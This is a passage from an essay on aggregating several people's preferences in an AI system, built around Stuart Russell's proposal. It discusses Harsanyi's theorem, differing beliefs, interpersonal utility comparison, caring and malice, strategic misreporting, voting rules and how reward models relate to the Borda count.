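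Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", in which people would choose policies by adding up utilities but refuse to call those utilities welfare. Greaves thinks this missed Sen's point, but she also thinks the point has no real content. Someone who says that one cube is twice as big as another could mean twice the side, face area or volume, and nothing about cubes settles which. She argues that "welfare" was similarly vague before decision theory, when people could say which life was better for someone but not exactly how much better. Harsanyi could not have got the word's precise meaning wrong, because it had none until he gave it one.

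John Broome and Mathias Risse used measurement theory to defend Harsanyi. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark agreed that they had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he did not think it justified Harsanyi's conclusion.

Greaves's defence is good as long as nobody has an independent way to measure welfare. If neuroscientists found one, it would make sense to ask whether utilities match it. The objection matters to Russell's proposal even though his machine satisfies preferences and does not claim to measure welfare, because he compares people by their subjective experience of happiness and suggests measuring dopamine. The scale he wants for Alice's preferences therefore partly measures how she feels, and her choices between gambles may not match it.

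### When people expect different things

Russell points out on pages 220 and 221 that the theorem depends on a hidden assumption that everyone starts with the same factual beliefs. He says any parent knows this isn't true even of siblings.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows how adding up preferences with fixed weights can go wrong when people have different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 20 units of utility from half the cake, 30 from all of it and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. A robot that gives them fixed equal weights always splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Suppose it instead gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, so both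 prefer this plan to an even split. No fixed weights would produce this plan, because with fixed weights the color makes no difference to how the robot divides the cake.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives the general rule. The robot should judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs and multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the robot then observes. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay in proportion and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

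Russell illustrates this in the book with two children. Alice wants to go to the movies and is sure it will rain. Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. He gives no probabilities, so suppose that Alice puts the chance of rain at 0.9 and Bob at 0.2, and that Robbie starts by weighting them equally. If it rains, the new weights are

Alice: 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

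Bob: 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18.

If it is sunny, Alice gets 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11 and Bob gets 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89. Robbie therefore takes them to the movies in the rain and to the beach in the sun. If each child gets 1 unit from their preferred outing and 0 from the other, they judge the plans in advance like this:

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Movies whatever the weather | 1 | 0 |
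| Beach whatever the weather | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Movies if it rains, beach if it is sunny | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Both children prefer the last plan to a coin toss. In effect, they have made a bet, and Robbie does what the winner wants. The plan also sounds like common sense, because beaches are better in the sun, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

Russell admits that the formula sounds inegalitarian, and its effects build up quickly. If the children made the same forecasts every day and it was sunny for five days, Bob's preferences would count more than 30,000 times as much as Alice's. Desai and colleagues tested a simulated robot on a frozen lake with a goal for each of its two owners. One owner was certain that the robot would never slip, and the other thought that one move in five would go wrong. When the robot slipped on its first move, the first owner's weight fell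 to zero and the robot headed for the second owner's goal. The researchers acknowledge that people who see themselves losing may be tempted to stop cooperating.

The rule also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. Two people who respected each other's judgement would probably bring their forecasts closer together after comparing them, leaving them less to bet on.

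The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin objected to the Pareto principle itself. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997 and published in 2015, he imagines a poor country with old traditions, whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward, and the rest because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave their way of life intact. Mongin argues that this agreement gives an international organization willing to build the bridge no reason to go ahead, because the people agree only because they make opposite predictions about its effects. His obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

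Alice and Bob likewise agree on Robbie's plan because each expects to win. Mongin would say that their agreement doesn't show the plan is right, though he wouldn't say the plan is wrong. He also discusses an impossibility theorem. If a decision-maker must have consistent beliefs and utilities of its own and must also follow every unanimous preference, then either one person's beliefs or utilities dictate its own, or no such decision-maker can exist. Desai and colleagues avoid this result because their robot judges each person's prospects by that person's forecast instead of its own, which is strange if the robot can predict the weather much better than the two children can.

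Russell's definition of preferences suggests an alternative. It has people compare possible lives as if they had watched films of both, so they don't need a forecast. Robbie could therefore take only the children's preferences from them, use its own forecast and keep their weights fixed. Harsanyi's theorem would then apply, since there would be only one set of beliefs. But if Alice and Bob were choosing a robot in advance, both would reject this one in favor of the robot that settles their bet. This is a serious drawback when two nations are deciding whether to build a powerful AI together, the case Desai and colleagues begin with, because both must agree before the project can go ahead. It matters much less for a robot looking after children, because their parents would probably want it to check the forecast.

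### Putting people on one scale

Robbie cannot add Alice's utility to Bob's unless it can measure both on the same scale. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1871 that this was impossible because "no common denominator of feeling" exists between minds. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. In Russell's example (p. 223), Alice may value a lollipop at +1 and a pinprick at −1, or at +1,000 and −1,000. Either way, she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so Robbie can't tell from her choices which scale is right.

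The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that adding up utilities would be a bad idea even if people could compare them. He imagined a "utility monster", whose pleasures and pains are many times more intense than other people's. A machine that maximized the total would keep taking resources from everyone else to give to the monster. Russell thinks it is not enough to reply that no such person exists, because humans are utility monsters compared with rats. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, a short restatement of Russell's argument, adds that people might pretend to be monsters to get a larger share. This is a serious problem for a machine that learns how strongly people feel by watching them.

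Russell is more optimistic than Jevons and Arrow about comparing people's happiness. If Alice and Bob react similarly to a lollipop, in both brain and behavior, he finds it odd to insist that one of them enjoys it a million times more. He also suggests using time as a common measure, for example by asking how a pinprick compares with five more minutes in an airport departure lounge. He suspects that people's scales differ, but "typically not by very large factors" (p. 224), and that machines could start with a rough guess and improve it by observation. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng also defends comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, where his unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. But this unit would give more weight to people who notice finer differences.

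Russell is probably right that comparing the strength of different people's preferences is meaningful. People do it whenever they give the last painkiller to whoever is in more pain. But small differences in scale can decide an outcome. Suppose Alice prefers option A to option B by 10 units, while Bob and Carol each prefer B by 3. A wins by 10 to 6. If Alice's numbers are twice as large as they should be, her real preference is only 5 units, and B wins by 6 to 5.

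One way around the problem is to score everyone's preferences on the same range. If each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, B wins by 2 to 1. But with only two options, this is a majority vote, and Alice's preference counts no more than anyone else's, even though it is stronger. Russell mentions a broader version in note 17 to the chapter, in which immediate death scores 0 and a maximally happy life scores 1. If everyone's full range were 100 of the original units, Alice's preference would be worth 0.10 and the other two 0.03 each, so A would win again. The result therefore depends on which end points the designer chooses.

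*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) avoids the need for a common scale by combining people's choices instead of their utilities. If Alice always chose A and the other two always chose B, an equally weighted planner would choose A one third of the time. This method also ignores how strongly Alice feels.

A machine that is unsure about the scale, as Russell recommends, has another problem, which is that its choice can depend on whose units it uses. Suppose one of Alice's units is equally likely to be worth half of one of Bob's or twice as much. Alice prefers A by 5 of her units, and Bob prefers B by 5 of his. Measured in Bob's units, Alice's preference is worth either 2.5 or 10, which averages 6.25, so the machine chooses A. Measured in Alice's units, Bob's preference averages 6.25, so the machine chooses B. Better evidence about Alice and Bob would reduce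 the problem, but until we have it, someone has to choose the unit.

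## Whose preferences count, and who decides how to combine them?

Even if everyone's preferences can be measured on one scale, a machine that adds them up must account for people caring about one another and sometimes hating one another.

### Preferences about other people

Russell models this with two people (p. 228 and note 27 to chapter 9). Let wA and wB be Alice's and Bob's own well-being, which covers things like shelter and safety. The caring factor CAB measures how much Alice cares about Bob's well-being, and CBA how much Bob cares about hers. Their utilities are

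UA = wA + CAB·wB

UB = wB + CBA·wA

and the sum is

UA + UB = (1 + CBA)·wA + (1 + CAB)·wB.

The weight on Alice's well-being is therefore 1 + CBA, which depends on how much Bob cares about her. If Alice is selfish (CAB = 0) and Bob cares about her as much as about himself (CBA = 1), her well-being counts twice as much as his.

Russell accepts that Bob will typically end up with less well-being than Alice. He thinks Bob "would be at peace with the outcome" and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself, but the model doesn't support this. Suppose a robot divides 100 units of food, and each person's well-being is the square root of their share. Alice cares only about her own well-being, while Bob cares about hers as much as his own. The sum of their utilities is highest when Alice gets 80 units and Bob gets 20, which gives Bob a utility of √20 + √80, or about 13.4. He would prefer an even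 split, which would give him 2√50, or about 14.1. The same happens whenever Alice is selfish and both of them get some food. At the best division, moving a little food from Alice to Bob leaves the sum essentially unchanged, and since Alice loses by it, Bob must gain. Bob gets less food because he cares about Alice. The robot could add up only people's own well-being instead, but then it would ignore everything they want for others, including what parents want for their children.

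Caring factors can also be negative. Russell uses the term "negative altruism" for wanting other people to be worse off for its own sake. Suppose three people hate Alice, each with a factor of −0.5. The weight on her well-being is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. If the machine takes 10 units of well-being from her, each of the three gains 5 units of utility, and the sum rises by 5. Even very mild hatred can make the weight negative if enough people share it. A million people with a factor of −0.000002 each would bring it down to −1.

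Harsanyi wanted to leave such preferences out of the sum, arguing that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. Russell agrees that designers may reasonably put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" (p. 229). Removing the negative factors returns Alice's weight to 1.

Ignoring malicious preferences is sensible, but Harsanyi's theorem no longer supports the resulting way of combining preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob hate each other so much that each would gladly lose one unit of well-being to see the other lose one. Both would then prefer a plan that takes one unit from each. A machine that ignores malice would reject the plan. That violates the Pareto principle, which the theorem assumes. Russell therefore needs a separate moral argument for ignoring malice. Harsanyi offers a good one, but no machine could learn it just by predicting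 what people want.

Envy and pride are harder to deal with because they are so common. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told Russell about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. In Russell's model, if Alice's envy has strength EAB, her utility becomes

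UA = (1 + EAB)·wA + (CAB − EAB)·wB.

Envy therefore offsets caring, and a machine may not be able to separate them. An Alice with a caring factor of 0.5 and envy of 0.25 has UA = 1.25·wA + 0.25·wB, so she will give up one unit of her own well-being only if Bob gains more than five. An Alice with a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy makes exactly the same choices. To ignore envy, the machine would have to treat the first Alice as much more generous than the second, but it could not tell from her choices which one it was serving. Pride enters the formula in the same way. Russell also worries that pride and envy may be essential to people's self-esteem, so ignoring them could do harm.

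Someone has to decide which preferences to leave out, and the candidates include more than malicious ones. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that people have preferences about other people's sexuality and private behaviour, which could restrict those people's freedom if a machine counted them automatically. Such preferences need not be malicious, since someone who wants the unmarried couple next door to stop living together may still wish them well.

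In a more extreme case, Russell wrote to Gardels that a right to life outranks a religious belief that requires killing. Hardly anyone would disagree, but a rule against malice does not produce this result, since the believer may feel no hatred and regard the killing as a duty. Adding up preferences does not guarantee it either, because the preferences of enough believers could outweigh those of one victim. For the right to life to prevail every time, the designers have to build that priority into the machine.

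### Animals and people not yet born

Russell thinks that counting animals for their own sake, and not just as far as people care about them, would mean building machines that care more about animals than humans do. He calls this "a difficult position to sustain" (p. 175). He adds in a note that giving every animal equal weight would be catastrophic, because Antarctic krill alone outnumber people fifty thousand to one. But a machine could count krill for their own sake and still give each one very little weight. Russell also co-wrote *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), which is more open to counting animals directly. It includes animals and small children among those with a stake in AI, and suggests that they might need dedicated representatives.

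People not yet born raise a different problem, because a machine's choices may affect how many of them there will be. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed group of people. A machine that maximized total utility would choose two trillion people with 1 unit each over ten billion people with 100 units each, since the totals are two trillion and one trillion. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximizing the average avoids it, but could favor a tiny population of extremely happy people. Russell suspects that the theory is missing some fundamental axioms, and thinks people need to find them before asking machines for help with problems such as climate change, where some solutions would reduce the population (p. 225).

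### Why people might mislead the machine

When a machine serves one person, that person has good reason to show it what they want. When it serves several people who disagree, each of them can gain by exaggerating. Suppose a robot watches two housemates set the thermostat and then uses the average. Alice likes 20 degrees and Bob likes 24, so if both are honest they get 22. If Bob sets it to 28 instead, the average is 24, which is what he wants. If Alice notices, she can set it to 12 and bring the average back to 20.

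An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a machine must serve a person whose preferences it has to learn. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), by Fickinger, Critch, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, extends the model to several people. It applies a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978. If a way of making group decisions gives everyone a best strategy that does not depend on what the others do, it must allow only two possible outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random between methods of these two kinds. None of these is an acceptable way to serve a whole population.

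Fickinger and colleagues showed that one widely used family of learning methods is easy to manipulate, because a computer can quickly find the most effective misleading behaviour. This is usually exaggeration, as in the thermostat example. They also cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its users. In less than a day, users taught it to make racist comments.

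Their remedy is to learn from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. If Bob has to sit in the room at 28 degrees, he has a reason to be honest. β measures how much the direct results of his own behaviour matter to him, compared with what the robot does later. Suppose he makes a single choice among options that are each worth a whole number of units to him, from 0 to M. He loses at least β by choosing anything other than his favourite and can gain at most M by influencing the robot, so he will be honest if β is greater than M. Smaller values of β also help. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to vote strategically falls from a third when β is 0 to a ninth when β is 1.

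The remedy is weakest when the machine is powerful. If exaggerating means Bob has to put up with one hot evening, but the robot will then run the heating for ten years, he may well think it is worth exaggerating. A machine whose decisions shaped the whole economy would give people much stronger reasons to exaggerate.

A robot that learns from people's choices can also miss a good compromise, even when they choose honestly. Suppose three lunches are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Alice, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Bob. The second lunch has the highest total, 0.8, but neither would choose it for themselves. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot let people choose in turn and reward them only for options they have not picked before, so that they reveal their second and third choices. Their guarantee gets weaker as the number of options grows, and they describe the general problem of preventing manipulation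 as open.

### Adding, multiplying or voting

One alternative to adding up utilities is to multiply them. Economists call the result the Nash product. It favors options that are acceptable to everyone, and any option that leaves someone with nothing scores zero. If option A gives Alice 10 units and Bob 1, and option B gives them 5 each, A has the higher sum (11 to 10) but B has the higher product (25 to 10).

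The product is one way to make contractualism precise. Contractualists think a rule is right if the people it affects could agree to it, or could not reasonably reject it. The woman three people hate could reasonably reject a rule that let a machine harm her for their pleasure.

Multiplying also removes the need for a common scale. If all of Alice's numbers are ten times larger, every product is ten times larger and the ranking stays the same. But the result depends on where each person's zero is. If Bob's zero were 10 units lower, A would give him 11 and B would give him 15, so A would win by 110 to 75. The product also breaks at least one of Harsanyi's conditions, since only a weighted sum satisfies them all.

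Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine compared the two rules in *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), an experiment on how people think groups with different preferences should compromise. Participants strongly preferred the Nash product's recommendations to the sum's. This is awkward for Russell because people's views about how to settle disagreements are preferences too, though it doesn't prove that multiplying is right.

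If a machine cannot compare the strength of different people's preferences, it can use only their rankings. Conitzer and colleagues want AI developers to learn from social choice theory, which has studied this situation since Arrow proved his impossibility theorem in 1951. Arrow asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. He also required that the group prefer A to B whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of A and B depend only on how individuals rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

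The usual way out is to let other options affect how the group ranks A and B. Many rules do this, and they often disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then A beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it drops the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, and B wins.

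Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to Russell's proposal, because his machine uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. But this requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. If those comparisons fail, the machine has only rankings and must combine them using one of these rules or a similar one.

Companies already use such a rule, intentionally or not, when they train a chatbot's reward model on raters' choices between pairs of replies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* why the model's scores follow the Borda count. When the model fits the data as well as it can, the average win rate it predicts for each reply equals that reply's actual win rate against a randomly chosen alternative. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the replies by win rate, as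 the Borda count does. In the example above, the chatbot would learn to favor C, although C has the fewest first places.

This result holds only with unlimited data and a separate score for every reply. Halpern and colleagues also report that many developers first replace the raters' answers with the majority view. The model then ranks replies by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example, A, B and C would tie with one win each.

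The Borda count also depends on which replies happen to be in the data. Suppose someone adds a clumsy paraphrase of A, which every rater places just below A. With four options, a first place earns three points, and A now wins with 43 points to C's 40, even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Real reward models also have to score all replies with one formula, which sometimes makes them give a higher score to a reply that every rater thought was worse.

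Russell did not propose any of this. Choices between two replies reveal little about how strongly each rater prefers one to the other. If 60 raters slightly prefer one reply and 40 strongly prefer the other, the first wins, even if the second has a much higher total utility. Halpern and colleagues describe research suggesting that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater instead of one would reveal much more about what different groups want.

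### Who should choose the rule?

Gabriel looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and for a process that gives those principles legitimacy. He rejects the search for the one correct moral theory because even someone who found it could not expect to convince everyone else, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He also thinks preferences are an unsafe basis for deciding what machines should do. People who have had few opportunities often learn to want less, so a machine that gave them what they wanted would help to keep them deprived.

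Gabriel considers three ways of finding principles for AI. One is to start from what people already agree on, such as basic human rights. Another is to use Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their own beliefs. They might insist that AI benefit the worst-off. The third is to let people discuss and vote on the principles. Each leaves a lot open. Protection from violence has wide support, but it does not settle what goals a machine should pursue, and rights to goods such as health care have less support in practice. Voting brings back some of the paradoxes that Arrow and others discovered.

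Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish between a machine that does what its operator wants and one that takes account of everybody it affects. They think a complete ranking of outcomes for society is unattainable in practice, so they would give machines a partial ranking that covers only the outcomes society can rank. A machine could then help prevent a pandemic without needing a ranking of sky colors. This avoids the most doubtful comparisons between people, but it gives the machine no guidance on the issues that divide them, where leaving things as they are also favors one side. Korinek and Balwit expect laws, markets and social norms to handle much of what the ranking leaves out.

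Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject a single machine that serves the combined preferences of humanity. They argue that nobody could compute the best action for such a machine, and that people would have reasons to misreport what they want. They would rather have many AI systems, each following norms negotiated for its role by the people it affects. For example, patients and staff could agree on how a hospital's scheduling system should treat emergencies without agreeing about anything else. This approach is closer to how societies already manage disagreement, but it works less well for something like the atmosphere, which everyone shares. People with more power also usually get more out of a negotiation.

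Russell's point to Gardels about unavoidable trade-offs applies to all these proposals, since negotiators and voters also make trade-offs, and theirs are often less visible than those in a formula. He also argues, in note 28 to chapter 9, that his approach can accommodate different moral theories. If some people hate inequality and others would prefer that nobody cared about it, the machine can count both views without deciding which is correct.

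Russell is right about the preferences that go into the sum, but adding them up relies on a moral theory that many people reject. Many contractualists believe that no number of small benefits to other people can justify a terrible harm to one person. Russell's machine would count that belief as one more preference, which enough small benefits could outweigh.
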